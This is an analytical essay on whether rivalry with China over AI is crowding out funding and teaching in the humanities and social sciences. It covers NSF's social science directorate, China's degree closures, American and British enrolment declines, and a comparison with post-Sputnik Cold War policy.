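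But political dislike doesn't explain everything either. Rhea Eskew, a psychologist at Northeastern University, studies how people detect colours, a subject with no obvious political content. His SBE grant ended in July 2026, and he has since shut down most of his laboratory because he has nowhere suitable to apply for new funding, according to *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral, cognitive science* (McMurray, 2026). If the administration had objected only to the politics of some research, it could have cancelled that research and kept funding the rest.

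Politics seems to have made social science a target for cuts, but usefulness to AI may determine which parts of it survive. NSF intends to move some continuing SBE grants to other directorates, and gives behavioural and cognitive science as examples. A former SBE programme director told McMurray that a scheme in computational neuroscience had better prospects than most, partly because it fits the administration's hopes for AI.

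### A directorate that is open on paper

NSF began winding down SBE before Congress had considered the request to abolish it. On 3 April 2026, the day the White House released the 2027 budget, NSF's leaders told staff they intended to close the directorate by the end of September. *NSF Taking Steps to Diminish, if not Dismantle, SBE Directorate*, by FABBS, a federation of psychology and brain science societies, reports that NSF also cancelled the panels that judge grant applications. Academics on loan from their universities were told to prepare to return.

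By the end of August, very little of the directorate's normal work was left:

- NSF had frozen hiring and was not replacing programme directors whose terms ended.
- On 17 August it announced 12 new calls for basic research, which NSF valued at more than $1.5 billion. None came from SBE.
- On 25 August it removed SBE from the list of directorates taking part in its graduate fellowships.

A spokesperson told McMurray that SBE "has not been shut down" and that the agency was planning prudently for the year ahead. The directorate does still exist, but researchers can't apply to it for funding because it isn't inviting applications. Without programme staff, it could not restart quickly even if Congress restored its money.

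Few people inside the agency were in a position to object. NSF has had no confirmed director for more than a year, and in April the administration dismissed all 22 members of the board that oversees it, according to COSSA's *Spotlight on NSF*. About 40 scientific societies, many in the physical sciences and engineering, have asked Congress to save the directorate.

The House and Senate have not yet agreed on NSF's budget for 2027. The House bill would give NSF $7.0 billion, a cut of 20%, and COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) notes that it neither protects nor abolishes SBE. The Senate version, released in mid-November, would provide about $8.83 billion. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that senators, in the report accompanying their bill, rejected the closure of SBE and complained that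 NSF had ignored the earlier limit on cuts. A temporary funding law runs out on 11 December.

In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee supports research on AI and quantum science "to enhance American competitiveness". It evidently thinks the country can pay for social science as well. The whole budget of SBE, NSF's social science directorate, was 2.4% of the agency's in 2024, so a shortage of money never forced anyone to choose between AI and social science. It is unclear how much the senators' support will achieve, since they complain that NSF did not follow Congress's instructions last time.

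### The July 2026 plan

*Science: A New Golden Age*, the White House's plan to move research money from universities to individual scientists and AI, makes the link with China more directly than NSF does. Kratsios wants less of the federal research and development budget, around $200 billion a year, to go to what he calls "legacy institutions" and more to quicker new organisations that concentrate on AI. He calls China's parity in research spending "a situation America did not face even during the Cold War", in a passage that Chow quotes. One of the main projects, the Genesis Mission, aims to use AI to double the productivity of American research.

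The White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls the plan the first full rethinking of American science policy in more than 80 years. Eos, a magazine for earth and space scientists, describes it as dismantling and rebuilding the way the government funds science. The White House issued a budget memorandum with the plan, and agencies had 90 days to explain how they would carry out the recommendations, according to the University of Washington's *OSTP Releases "Science* (2026). Agencies must also build the recommendations into their budget requests for 2028.

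NSF adopted the plan's direction in September. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, NSF's acting head, Stone (2026), promised that the agency would use AI to speed up discovery, support promising students and early-career researchers, and redouble its commitment to basic research. The last promise is hard to reconcile with a request to cut the agency by more than half.

The plan can't have caused SBE's losses, which began more than a year earlier, but it could make them harder to reverse. Most social scientists who do basic research are at universities, and few could move to an AI start-up or an industrial laboratory if federal money went there instead. Grants to individuals might suit them well, though, because an economist or a historian often needs time more than equipment. They would benefit only if agencies let them apply, and NSF's new fellowship rules suggest that agencies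 might not.

### The humanities had little to lose

NSF hardly funds the humanities, which are the job of the National Endowment for the Humanities. For 2026 Trump requested $38 million to close the endowment, but Congress gave it $207 million, according to George Mason University. The endowment received the same amount in 2023, so inflation has reduced what it can buy, but nobody has moved its budget to AI.

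The changes within that budget are more serious. In April 2025 the endowment cancelled more than 1,400 grants, telling recipients that it was redirecting its money to serve the president's agenda. It then set aside millions of dollars for statues of American heroes and for the country's 250th anniversary. Since the total budget held steady, these patriotic projects seem to have crowded out the cancelled ones. The race with China had very little to do with it.

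In 2024 the endowment awarded $2.7 million, just over 1% of its annual budget, for five university centres to study how AI affects culture and society. The grants paid philosophers and historians to work on AI, so the money stayed within the humanities, though it might leave less for research on other subjects, such as medieval trade.

Cutting US federal research funding for the humanities would free little money for AI. In *Humanities Decline in Darkness*, Christopher Newfield (2024) calculated that the humanities received $69 million, or 0.13%, of the roughly $54 billion that the federal government gave universities for research in a year. Moving all $69 million to the National Science Foundation would increase its 2025 spending on AI by about 7%. Newfield's figures come from a survey for 2022, so the humanities' small share can't be the result of anything Trump has done since.

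Newfield's work suggests that any crowding out is more likely to happen inside universities. Humanities researchers get only a tenth of their research money from the federal government, and much of the rest comes from universities themselves. Universities spent about $25 billion of their own money on research that year, much of it from student fees and state grants. Many administrators assume that outside grants cover the cost of science, leaving the university's own funds free to support the humanities. Newfield found that universities instead use these funds in ways that preserve the funding gap between science and the humanities.

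A university that wins a large federal grant for AI may therefore have to spend some of its own money on buildings, computers and staff. If it covers this by leaving a philosophy post empty, the humanities lose funding even though no official in Washington decided that they should. Newfield complains that universities seldom publish how they divide their research funds, so the kind of crowding out that matters most to the humanities is also the hardest to detect.

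### Britain and China

Britain also wants to lead in AI, and its example suggests that rivalry over AI is not enough on its own to drain money from the social sciences and the humanities. Its main public funder, UK Research and Innovation, said in early 2026 that it would spend £1.6 billion on AI over four years, but it has not closed the two councils that support these fields. One of them, the Arts and Humanities Research Council, also pays for a programme of about £16 million that brings artists, philosophers and lawyers into work on responsible AI.

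British humanities scholars have lost money in other ways. In 2023 the council announced it would cut the number of new doctoral students it funds from 425 a year to 300 by the end of the decade. It made that decision well before the £1.6 billion plan, so the plan did not cause it, though a larger budget would have reduced the need for the cut. Britain's ministers talk about AI mainly as a source of economic growth, so the country offers weaker evidence than China about the effects of rivalry.

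China's government funds social science and the humanities through the National Social Science Fund, which covers philosophy, history, literature and religion as well as economics and law. The fund began in 1986 with about 5 million yuan a year and gave out more than 1 billion yuan a year in the 2010s. It is still far smaller than the fund for natural science, but the government kept funding philosophy while planning to lead the world in AI by 2030.

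Its reasons were political. The Communist Party's propaganda department oversees the fund, and in 2016 Xi Jinping called for a philosophy and social science with Chinese characteristics. Applicants do best with topics the Party wants studied, including its own theory and history. A Chinese historian may therefore get a grant more easily than an American historian would, but have more difficulty getting one for a question that officials don't want studied.

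## Are universities closing humanities and arts programmes because of the AI race?

Governments can favour technical fields through teaching as well as research grants. China's government can do this directly because universities must register every undergraduate degree programme with the education ministry or get approval for it, and officials limit how many students each university takes.

In February 2023 China's education ministry and four other departments told universities to change about 20% of their programmes by 2025. Their reform plan required universities to open programmes suited to new technologies and industries and drop those that didn't fit the country's economic and social needs. It also required provinces to suspend admissions to programmes with poor teaching or very low graduate employment. The plan doesn't mention AI or any foreign rival.

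Two years later, at a meeting in April 2025, officials called the reform a key step in seizing the high ground in science and technology and a way to match graduates with jobs, according to a Hangzhou Normal University bulletin. Zou's *Universities adjust majors for strategy* (2025) reports that in August the Communist Party issued a further plan, for 2025 to 2027, which calls for new disciplines to serve "strategic emerging industries and future industries".

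Provinces also put pressure on universities. Zhejiang pays universities more per student in subjects that serve its manufacturing industries, which makes students in other subjects less attractive. Caixin's *China’s ‘Unprecedented’ Plan to Reengineer Its Universities* (2025) reports that one province ordered every university to close 40% of its programmes, starting with those unrelated to the province's key industries. One lecturer's university closed 15 programmes, including international trade and a course for teachers of Chinese as a foreign language.

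Between 2021 and 2025, Chinese universities opened 10,200 undergraduate programmes and closed or suspended 12,200, according to China Daily (2026). A programme here means one subject at one university, and China had about 62,800 in the spring of 2025. Some closures did not affect students, because the 2023 plan requires universities to close any programme that has admitted nobody for five years.

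### Which subjects China has closed

*China's universities cut 12,000 'obsolete' degrees amid race to embrace AI era* (Yang, 2026) reports that the cuts fell mainly on the arts, humanities, foreign languages and management. A Chinese newspaper reviewed the ministry's figures for 2024 and found that most of the cancelled programmes were in the liberal arts, according to China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press.

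The Hangzhou bulletin includes a national list of the 100 subjects that universities had abolished most often since 2021. Adding up the list's figures by field gives a different impression.

| Field | Programmes abolished | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 903 | 31% |
| Management | 679 | 24% |
| Science and mathematics | 375 | 13% |
| Arts, including design and music | 329 | 11% |
| Languages, literature and media | 285 | 10% |
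| Economics, education, law and politics | 297 | 10% |
| Agriculture | 19 | 1% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the term "liberal arts". In China it usually covers management, economics, law and education as well as the humanities. By that definition, 55% of these closures were in the liberal arts. The arts, languages, literature and media together made up only 21%, and some of those programmes were in advertising and secretarial studies.

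The languages and literature group doesn't seem to have lost more than its size would predict either. In official figures for Fujian province, literature, a category that includes languages and media, had about 10% of undergraduates in 2021, the same as its share of the closures. But one province is a rough guide to the country, and the national list leaves out the latest round of cuts and all suspended programmes, which outnumbered abolished ones by 2,220 to 1,428 in 2024. The arts may have done worse in those suspensions and cuts.

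The list also includes closures in technical subjects. Universities closed 96 programmes in information and computing science and 45 in network engineering, but opened 322 in artificial intelligence and closed none. Among languages, they closed more Japanese and Korean programmes than they opened, but opened 37 in English and closed 28. In the arts, they closed 69 programmes in product design and 37 in animation, but opened 78 in digital media art and closed 15.

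### Fudan's cut and the arts closures

The best-known case is Fudan University in Shanghai, a leading Chinese university with a traditional strength in the humanities. In early 2025 its president, Jin Li, said that the humanities' share of new students would fall from 30–40% to 20%, while engineering would expand into six new colleges for fields such as chips and robotics (China Daily, *Humanities Studies Take Back Seat as AI Surges Ahead*, 2025). If Fudan admits the same number of students, the humanities will lose a third to a half of their places. China Media Project describes a smaller cut of up to 20%, but Asia Business Daily's *Universities Expand Science and Engineering with Government Support* gives the same figures as China Daily.

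Jin told a newspaper that he wanted students who could cope with an uncertain future, and asked how many liberal arts undergraduates "will be needed in the current era". That is mostly an argument about jobs. Fudan's Party secretary, Qiu Xin, said the reforms would meet national priorities and promised not to weaken the foundations of the humanities. Neither man mentioned the United States in these remarks, but experts quoted by China Daily said the latest expansion of China's elite universities reflected growing technological rivalry with America, especially in chips and AI.

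Fudan's decision is the clearest example of technical subjects crowding out the humanities in Chinese university teaching, because technical subjects gain the share that the humanities lose. Two other elite universities, Tsinghua and Peking, instead each added 150 undergraduate places in 2025, on top of about 3,500, and gave priority to AI and other technical or medical fields. This reduces the humanities' share of students without cutting any humanities places.

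Several Chinese universities are cutting or suspending arts courses. In March 2026 the Communication University of China, in Beijing, said it would cut 16 majors, including translation and photography. Sichuan University planned to drop 39 programmes, among them musicology, performance and animation (Ji, *Strategic shifts*, 2026). Jilin University suspended 19, six of them in the arts, according to Chinascope, a site that summarises Chinese news. Shandong University's list of affected programmes included world history, but also civil engineering.

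Some of the majors described as cut were merged with others. According to Digital Camera World, the Communication University combined photography with video production and merged some of its other majors too. Ji describes a similar change at East China Normal University, which has started a degree in computational linguistics for students who know both language and programming. Such courses may preserve some humanities teaching, although they will include less literature.

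The Communication University's leaders blamed AI for their decision, but they meant the technology, not the race between countries. If software can translate a contract or produce an advertising photograph, fewer people will pay for a degree in translation or photography, whether or not countries are competing. Yingyi Ma, a sociologist at Syracuse University, attributes the closures in China to both national planning and AI translation tools (Maxwell School's *Yingyi Ma Speaks With Rest of World About Chinese Universities* (2026)). AI cannot account for all the language closures, because 109 Chinese universities cancelled foreign-language programmes between 2018 and 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT, according to Asia News Network's *Music is out, AI is in*.

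### Has China expanded history and philosophy?

Some Western academics, by contrast, cite China as a country that is investing more in the humanities. Freshwater, vice-chancellor of the University of Auckland, writes in *How Should We Live Our Lives?* that China has "dramatically expanded investment in history, philosophy, cultural studies and social sciences" while Western governments cut them back. She gives no figures, and she is making a case for the humanities at home.

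Official policy gives her some support. In its 2023 reform plan, the Chinese government promised to build up philosophy and history as basic subjects and to create a Chinese school of philosophy and social science. Neither subject appears on the national list of frequent closures, so universities abolished no more than about a dozen programmes in either. The government also kept funding research in both through its national social science fund.

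But neither subject appears among the 100 that universities opened most often, the lowest of which had 18 new programmes. They opened many more programmes in political subjects, including 43 in Marxist theory and 43 in ideological and political education. If the state has been investing heavily in the humanities, it has spent at least part of the money on teaching its own doctrine.

The few student numbers available don't show an expansion either. In Fujian, undergraduates in philosophy fell from 516 in 2015 to 180 in 2021, and in history from 1,726 to 1,642, while the total in all subjects rose by 14%. Almost all of the fall in philosophy happened in 2017, so it may reflect one university's decision or a change in how officials classified a course. The figures also end before the 2023 plan, so they can't disprove Freshwater's claim about later spending, but the evidence so far suggests that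 China has protected history and philosophy rather than greatly expanded them.

### Japan's letter of 2015

Japan's government put pressure on the humanities before the AI race began. In June 2015 the education minister, Hakubun Shimomura, wrote to the country's 86 national universities about their plans for the next six years. He asked them to review their faculties of teacher training, humanities and social sciences, and to abolish them or convert them to fields that better met society's needs.

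The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's researchers, objected to the letter, and so did Keidanren, the main business federation, which said companies wanted graduates with a broad education. The universities of Tokyo and Kyoto refused to comply. But in a newspaper survey that year, 26 of the 60 national universities with such faculties said they would close or shrink some of them. The ministry later said it had worded the letter badly and had mainly meant teacher-training courses that didn't lead to a teaching licence.

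Shimomura's reasons included the falling number of 18-year-olds and the demand for particular kinds of graduates. His government did want to compete internationally, and aimed to get ten Japanese universities into the world's top 100. But it wasn't responding to an AI race, since China's AI plan came two years later. Even without such a race, governments that want universities to serve the economy are likely to question the humanities, so China might still have ordered many of its closures.

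### The American decline

In the United States, the clearest change is that fewer students are choosing the humanities. Americans earned 164,847 bachelor's degrees in the humanities in 2025, according to figures from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that Higher Ed Dive reported in September 2026. That was the fewest since 1991 and nearly a third fewer than in 2012.

The fall began in 2012, five years before China published its AI plan and ten years before ChatGPT. The 2008 financial crisis fits the timing better. Many 2012 graduates had entered university before or during the crash, while later students chose their subjects when jobs were scarce and tuition was rising. A shortage of young people can't be the main reason, because American universities went on to award more bachelor's degrees overall than in 2012, which means students were moving to other fields.

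The race could still have sped up the decline after 2017, for example by persuading students that technical work mattered more to the country. Such an effect would probably show up in computing, where the number of degrees more than doubled in the decade after 2012. But technology companies also hired eagerly and paid well in those years.

Recent enrolment figures suggest that young people pay more attention to the job market than to national strategy. In autumn 2026 undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12%, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures that Business Standard reported in October. Over two years undergraduate programmes in the field lost 18% of their students and graduate programmes 27%, while enrolment in all subjects together rose slightly. American leaders were talking about winning the AI race as much as ever, but coding jobs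 for new graduates were disappearing. Some of the fall may reflect students moving to data science or engineering, which the Clearinghouse counts separately.

Humanities doctorates have fallen even faster than bachelor's degrees. The American Academy of Sciences and Letters, a different body from the one that counted the bachelor's degrees, studied almost 500,000 American dissertations from 1960 to 2025. The number in the humanities had fallen 49% since 2015, compared with 4.5% in the social sciences (Sanchez, *New Data Shows Steep Decline in Humanities Ph.D.s in Last Decade*, 2026). The academy has links to a conservative think tank and complains that fewer dissertations are about beauty and more about power and identity. That doesn't affect the count, but it is a reason to be cautious about the academy's view of the causes.

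A humanities doctorate often takes about seven years, so most people who finished in 2025 started around 2018. Those who might have finished in 2016 or 2017 were deciding whether to apply soon after the financial crisis, when universities were hiring few new historians or literary scholars. The pattern within social science doesn't look like an effect of the race either. Dissertations in economics and political science fell more than those in anthropology and communications. One would expect the opposite if rivalry with China were drawing students towards mathematical subjects or the study of power between states.

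American universities have also closed degree programmes. In 2023 West Virginia University, facing a deficit of about $45 million, voted to drop 28 majors, including nearly all its foreign-language degrees. In 2025 Indiana passed a law that set a minimum number of graduates for each public degree programme, and its public universities then agreed to end, suspend or merge about 400 programmes in all kinds of subjects. In both places the stated reasons were money and low demand.

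Some recent cuts result from federal government actions, but they don't look like AI crowding out the humanities. In October 2025 the Harvard Crimson reported that Harvard planned to cut doctoral admissions over two years by about 60% in the arts and humanities and by more than 75% in the sciences. Harvard was short of money, partly because of its fight with the Trump administration over research grants, and wasn't moving places from the humanities to the sciences.

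### Why British universities are cutting

British universities have announced many cuts in 2026. In June the University of Exeter put 500 staff at risk of redundancy and planned to cut about 150 academic jobs. Critics called this an existential threat to its humanities, while the university cited financial pressure and changing student demand (*University of Exeter cuts an 'existential threat to humanities'*, Times Higher Education, 2026). Edinburgh, Nottingham and Glasgow have also reported losing humanities staff or courses.

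The British Academy, the national body for the humanities and social sciences, warned in July that large parts of the country were becoming "cold spots" where nobody can study certain subjects. Classics, languages and theology are among the worst affected, and some universities are now withdrawing English too (Choudhry, *Financially unstable universities continue to cut humanity courses*, 2026). Students who can't afford to move to another city to study Latin, or who have to live at home because of a job or a sick parent, have to choose something else. The academy therefore talks about a "crisis of social mobility" as well as the loss of research.

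The cuts extend well beyond the humanities. More than 300 social science programmes disappeared in a year, and specialist master's degrees in social science and business were cut most, according to Times Higher Education's *Specialist master’s ‘main victims’ of course-cutting spree* (2026). The number of jobs in business and management departments fell by 5%. Times Higher Education's *Humanities hardest hit as early career opportunities disappear* (2026) reports that entry-level academic posts have become scarcer, especially in history and classics, while senior posts have not fallen as much.

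Universities are short of money partly because the government froze the maximum fee for home students in England at £9,250 from 2017 to 2025, while prices rose by about a third. Universities made up the difference by charging foreign students more, but in 2024 ministers stopped most foreign master's students from bringing their families, which discouraged many from coming. Specialist master's courses were an obvious place to save. Demography is a poor explanation for now, because the number of British 18-year-olds has been rising.

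British ministers have also deliberately favoured technical subjects. In 2021 they had the English regulator halve a teaching grant for arts courses, from £243 to £121.50 a student, to spend more on science, medicine and other priorities. This was crowding out in the strict sense, but the priorities included nursing, which has little to do with competing in AI, and the cut was tiny compared with the tuition fee. Asked about the cuts in 2026, the education department said that its reforms would restore universities as "engines of growth, aspiration and opportunity".

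### How much the race explains

Humanities enrolment has fallen significantly over the past decade in 80% of OECD member countries, according to OECD figures cited by China Daily. Few of those countries expect to lead the world in AI. If the race were the main cause, the decline should be mostly in countries whose governments talk about it and mostly since 2017, but it isn't. A shared cause, such as students' worries about work, explains the decline better than a contest between two powers.

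The case that the AI race is closing humanities and arts programmes is strongest in China, where officials decide which degrees exist and openly cite technological competition as one of their reasons. Fudan has moved places from the humanities to engineering. Yet more than 16% of young Chinese were unemployed when Yang wrote, and a government with millions of jobless graduates would have reason to close weak courses even if it had no rival, including courses such as hotel management that have no bearing on the race. The race explains what Chinese universities have opened, such as hundreds of AI degrees, much better than it explains what they have closed.

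Demography and the economy prompted Japan's 2015 letter, not AI. In the United States, the race has had at most a small influence on teaching so far, since the decline began too early for the race to have caused it and students have begun to leave computing as well. The race could matter more in future if states or the federal government paid universities by subject, as Zhejiang does.

British universities are closing humanities and arts programmes mainly because tuition fees haven't kept up with inflation, fewer foreign students are coming, and demand for some courses has fallen. The government could save the last theology degree in a region without slowing its AI plans, but it would have to pay for a course that few students choose.

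## Did the Cold War technology race crowd out the humanities?

The United States has been in a technology race before. On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A country that could launch a satellite could probably also send a nuclear warhead to an American city, and many Americans blamed their schools for letting the Soviets get ahead. If technology races crowd out the humanities, we should see evidence of it in the decade after Sputnik.

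### What Congress paid for after Sputnik

Eleven months after the launch of Sputnik, President Eisenhower signed the *National Defense Education Act of 1958*, with which the U.S. Congress hoped to end an "educational emergency". Congress listed modern foreign languages next to science and mathematics as subjects that too few Americans had studied. The usual description of the act leaves out the languages. For example, Peterson (2021), in *National Defense Education Act of 1958*, describes it as an effort to encourage new mathematicians and scientists.

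| Main sums authorised, 1959–62 | $ million | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and supervision for schools | 300 | Science, mathematics, modern languages |
| Low-interest student loans | 295 | Any, with special consideration for future schoolteachers and for students strong in science, mathematics, engineering or a modern language |
| Testing and guidance for school pupils | 88 | Any |
| University language centres and courses for language teachers | up to 61 | Modern languages and the study of world regions |

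Congress also created 5,500 graduate fellowships, with a preference for future university teachers, and did not reserve them for scientists.

Under the language programme, the government would pay up to half the cost of centres teaching languages that the country needed and that few Americans could study. A centre could also teach other subjects needed for a "full understanding" of the places where people spoke the language. Congress gave history, political science, linguistics, economics, sociology, geography and anthropology as examples. Universities had been building up this combination, called area studies, since the 1940s, largely with foundation money. The Ford Foundation alone gave about $270 million between 1953 and 1966.

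Officials first gave priority to Arabic, Chinese, Hindi-Urdu, Japanese, Portuguese and Russian. Chinese and Russian were the languages of communist rivals, and most of the others were spoken in regions where the United States was competing with those rivals for influence. Fear of Russia also led the government to pay people to study Russian history.

Subjects without an obvious link to security did worse. Because the government matched what schools spent on equipment for science but not for history, a school board with $1,000 could buy $2,000 worth of microscopes but only $1,000 worth of maps for history lessons. This gave schools a reason to neglect history even if nobody cut its budget. *Public Law 88-665* (1964) partly corrected this by extending the equipment grants to history, civics, geography, English and reading.

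### How the humanities asked for a share

By then, three scholarly organisations had sponsored a Commission on the Humanities. Its 20 members, mostly university presidents and professors, reported in April 1964 under Barnaby Keeney, the president of Brown University. They welcomed federal spending on science but argued that universities had become unbalanced because science had plenty of money and the humanities had little. Science grants often required universities to add their own money, and students could see which subjects were well funded. Newfield made much the same complaint about university budgets 60 years later, so this kind of crowding out is far older than the AI race.

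The commission wanted a national foundation for the humanities to match the National Science Foundation (NSF), according to *The National Endowment for the Humanities*, an official history from the end of Lyndon Johnson's presidency. The first bill in Congress borrowed parts of the law that set up the NSF.

Keeney and his colleagues also used national leadership as an argument for the humanities. In a passage reproduced in EDSITEment's *Excerpt from the Report of the Commission on the Humanities* (2018), they wrote that world leadership could not rest only on "superior force, vast wealth, or preponderant technology", and that other countries would follow the United States only if they respected its goals. They thought foreigners found it hard to understand a country that spent billions on defence and did little for its people's creative abilities. Johnson endorsed the proposal that September,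 calling the values of a free society "as vital to our national success" as technical skills.

Congress copied the argument almost word for word into the *National Foundation on the Arts and the Humanities Act of 1965*, which created separate endowments for the arts and the humanities. The act declared that American leadership "cannot rest solely upon superior power, wealth, and technology", and that the country also had to win respect "as a leader in the realm of ideas and of the spirit".

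Leadership was only one reason for the bill. Congress also wanted citizens to be masters of their technology and not its "unthinking servant", and the commission had worried that Americans with shorter working weeks would not know how to fill their free time. Opponents in the House complained that the bill was rushed and confusingly structured, and that subsidies might lower cultural standards. One congressman tried to add belly dancing and poker to the definition of the arts. The official history records no objection that the money would do more good in science.

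But the sums were small. Congress gave the humanities endowment $5.5 million for its first year, little more than half of what Johnson had requested, and $3 million of that could only be used to match private gifts. NSF received about $480 million that year. The new endowment did very little to correct the imbalance the commission had complained about.

### Growth, then decline

Students kept choosing the humanities after Sputnik, with record numbers taking English, even though federal money was going mainly to science. American universities awarded about 20,000 bachelor's degrees in English in 1960 and about 64,000 in 1971, according to federal education statistics, while degrees in all subjects slightly more than doubled. The National Science Foundation's budget grew much faster, from about $40 million in 1958 to nearly $500 million in 1968.

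The race explains only part of the growth in the humanities. The baby boomers were reaching university age, and the number of American students rose from about 3.6 million in 1959 to 8.6 million in 1970, so universities needed more teachers in nearly every subject. Britain had no part in the race to the moon, but it opened new universities in the same decade, several of them strong in the arts and humanities.

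The number of English degrees then halved, to about 32,000 in 1981, while the total for all subjects kept rising. Americans had already landed on the moon, and relations with Moscow had been easier for much of the 1970s, so a fiercer race can't have caused the fall. Jobs are a better explanation, since students were moving to business and other subjects that seemed to lead to work, and women who might once have become English teachers had more careers to choose from.

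### What security money cost

Students who took federal loans or fellowships under the National Defense Education Act of 1958 had to swear allegiance to the United States and sign a statement that they did not support overthrowing its government. Harvard and Yale were among the universities that left the loan program in protest, and Congress dropped the statement requirement in 1962.

Security funding also influenced which questions scholars asked. The historian Mark Solovey argues that the main sponsors of Cold War social science, including the armed forces, favoured work that resembled natural science, with measurable results and practical uses. A sociologist with a statistical model of unrest could find a sponsor more easily than one asking whether the unrest was justified.

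The best-known example is Project Camelot, which the US Army planned in 1964 through a research office at American University in Washington. Social scientists were to model why revolutions and civil wars break out and what governments could do to prevent them. The planned budget was about $6 million over several years, more than the National Endowment for the Humanities received for its first year.

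The project collapsed before the main research began. In 1965 an American anthropologist approached Chilean academics about it without telling them that the army was funding it. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist in Santiago who had refused an invitation to take part, told colleagues what he knew. Chilean politicians and newspapers denounced the project as spying, and the American ambassador, who had known nothing about it, complained to Washington. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, cancelled it in July, less than three months before Johnson signed the humanities act.

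Secrecy was only part of the problem. The army had assumed that governments should prevent revolutions, so its researchers would have studied how to stop rebels without asking whether American support for a dictator had helped provoke them. Such work continued after Camelot was cancelled. Joy Rohde, another historian, has shown that much of it moved from universities to private contractors, where other scholars had less chance to criticise it.

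Area studies fared better in the Cold War than Camelot did. In a history of American experts on the Soviet Union, David Engerman finds that the field produced serious scholarship on Russian history and literature as well as advice for officials. In 1968 a group of young specialists on Asia organised against the Vietnam War, although the government had paid to expand their field. Area studies fared better partly because language fellowships paid for training and left recipients free to choose what to study later, whereas Camelot would have paid people to answer the army's question.

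### Language and area studies in 2026

The 1958 language programme still exists as Title VI of the Higher Education Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Language and International Studies* (2005) calls it one of the oldest continuous federal programmes for higher education.

Title VI's worst cut before 2025 had nothing to do with AI. Congress cut the combined budget of Title VI and Fulbright-Hays, a smaller programme for study abroad, from $125.9 million in 2010 to $75.8 million in 2011, according to the Coalition for International Education's *FY 2027 Funding Proposal* (2026). After 2019 Congress raised it, reaching $85.7 million in 2023. The coalition, which lobbies for these programmes, says the number of Americans studying languages closely follows Title VI funding. But by its own figures, language enrolments fell by 16.6% between 2016 and 2021, while funding was flat or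 rising.

In 2025 the U.S. Department of Education ended the Title VI grants, writing that they "do not advance American interests or values". Members of the House counted roughly 350 cancelled grants, which included more than 1,500 fellowships, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Beyer (2026).

This was crowding out, but by other education spending rather than AI. EducationCounsel (2025) reported that the department put the $85 million towards a one-off payment to historically Black and tribal colleges. According to the National Education Policy Center, charter schools and civics teaching also received more than Congress had intended that year, as the administration moved money out of several education programmes.

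Congress then provided $80.7 million for 2026, less than half of the 2010 amount after adjusting for inflation. On 25 September, five days before the budget year ended, the administration asked Congress to cancel $69.6 million of the $70.3 million meant for Title VI. Congress normally has 45 days to consider such a request, and the government must spend the money if Congress doesn't agree, but a request made this late lets the money expire first (Hermes, 2026, *Trump rescinds funds from higher ed programs*). The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, considers the method illegal (Spitalniak, 2026, *Trump targets $70M for international scholars in $810M funding clawback*).

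The administration complained of "woke and wasteful projects", much as it had when it proposed cutting social science. *How Trump’s Pocket Rescissions Could Affect Higher Ed* (Blake, 2026) reported the opposing argument that losing language specialists would weaken national security and leave the country less able to respond to a crisis.

The administration's plans for the programmes are unclear. NAFSA's *Fiscal Year 2027 International Education Appropriations Request* lists a presidential request of $81 million for 2027, which would keep them going. But NAICU's *Washington Update* (2026) reports that the Education Department has proposed scrapping their regulations, and that universities had until 31 July to comment.

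The armed forces still want linguists. The 2026 spending package raised funding for a Defense Department language grant programme by 50%, according to LINGUIST List's *Language Education Wins in FY26 Minibus, WLARA Funding Increase*.

The AI contest has not produced anything like the language programme of 1958. The National Security Commission on AI modelled an education act on it in 2021 but left out languages. Supporters of area studies still appeal to national security, but neither the House letter nor the coalition's proposal mentions AI. Fewer people may need to learn Chinese for routine translation now that AI can do it, but the centres also teach the history and politics that help a reader judge what a document means.

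### How far the comparison goes

The humanities in America grew after Sputnik even as the country raced for technology, so such a race doesn't have to crowd them out. But we can't conclude that the race caused the growth, because the baby boom and a strong economy were also helping.

Money was also much easier to find then. Federal spending on research and development reached almost 2% of the economy in 1964 and is now well under 1%. In 1958 Congress could pay for language centres without taking money from physics, whereas the president's 2027 budget request would cut the NSF by more than half.

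Politicians after Sputnik also had a different idea from today's politicians of what they needed to win, and they paid students to learn about the Soviet Union. In 2026 NSF stopped offering graduate fellowships in international relations, and the administration tried to cancel nearly all Title VI funding. Its stated reasons were mostly political, so the contrast with 1958 is poor evidence that an AI race is worse for the humanities than a space race.

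American history is also a poor guide to China, where the Communist Party decides which questions historians can safely ask. The Soviet Union would be a closer comparison, although it had no private universities or foundations to make up for what the state neglected.

Congress created the National Endowment for the Humanities in 1965, eight years after Sputnik. In 2025, eight years after China published its AI plan, Trump asked Congress for money to close the endowment, though Congress kept its budget level. But if ChatGPT's release in late 2022 alarmed the public as Sputnik did, the eight years end in 2030.

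## What does AI lose when history, social science and the arts are left out?

Defenders of history, social science and the arts make three claims. They say that AI works worse when its makers know too little about the people who use it, that governments regulate AI worse when they know too little history and political science, and that these fields deserve support even if they do nothing for AI. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

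### Why other scientists defended social science

On 12 May 2026, 38 scientific organisations wrote to Congress to oppose the closure of the National Science Foundation's social science directorate (SBE). The signatories included the main American societies for mathematics, astronomy and AI research, a society of physics teachers, and two optics societies. The Computing Research Association signed and published the letter (CRA, 2026).

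The societies supported the administration's priority for AI and quantum science, but warned that abolishing SBE would undermine it and was "ultimately self-defeating for the nation". They wrote that other parts of NSF would have to hire their own behavioural researchers, and that problems such as cybersecurity and AI's effects on society are partly about people. They also mentioned the economists who won Nobel prizes after NSF supported their work. One, Paul Milgrom, helped design the auctions the US government has used since 1994 to sell radio frequencies to phone companies.

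Most members of these societies get their NSF money from other directorates, so they were not simply defending their own grants. They still had a stake, because a government that can close one directorate could also close theirs. They gave no example of an AI system that failed because its makers ignored social science.

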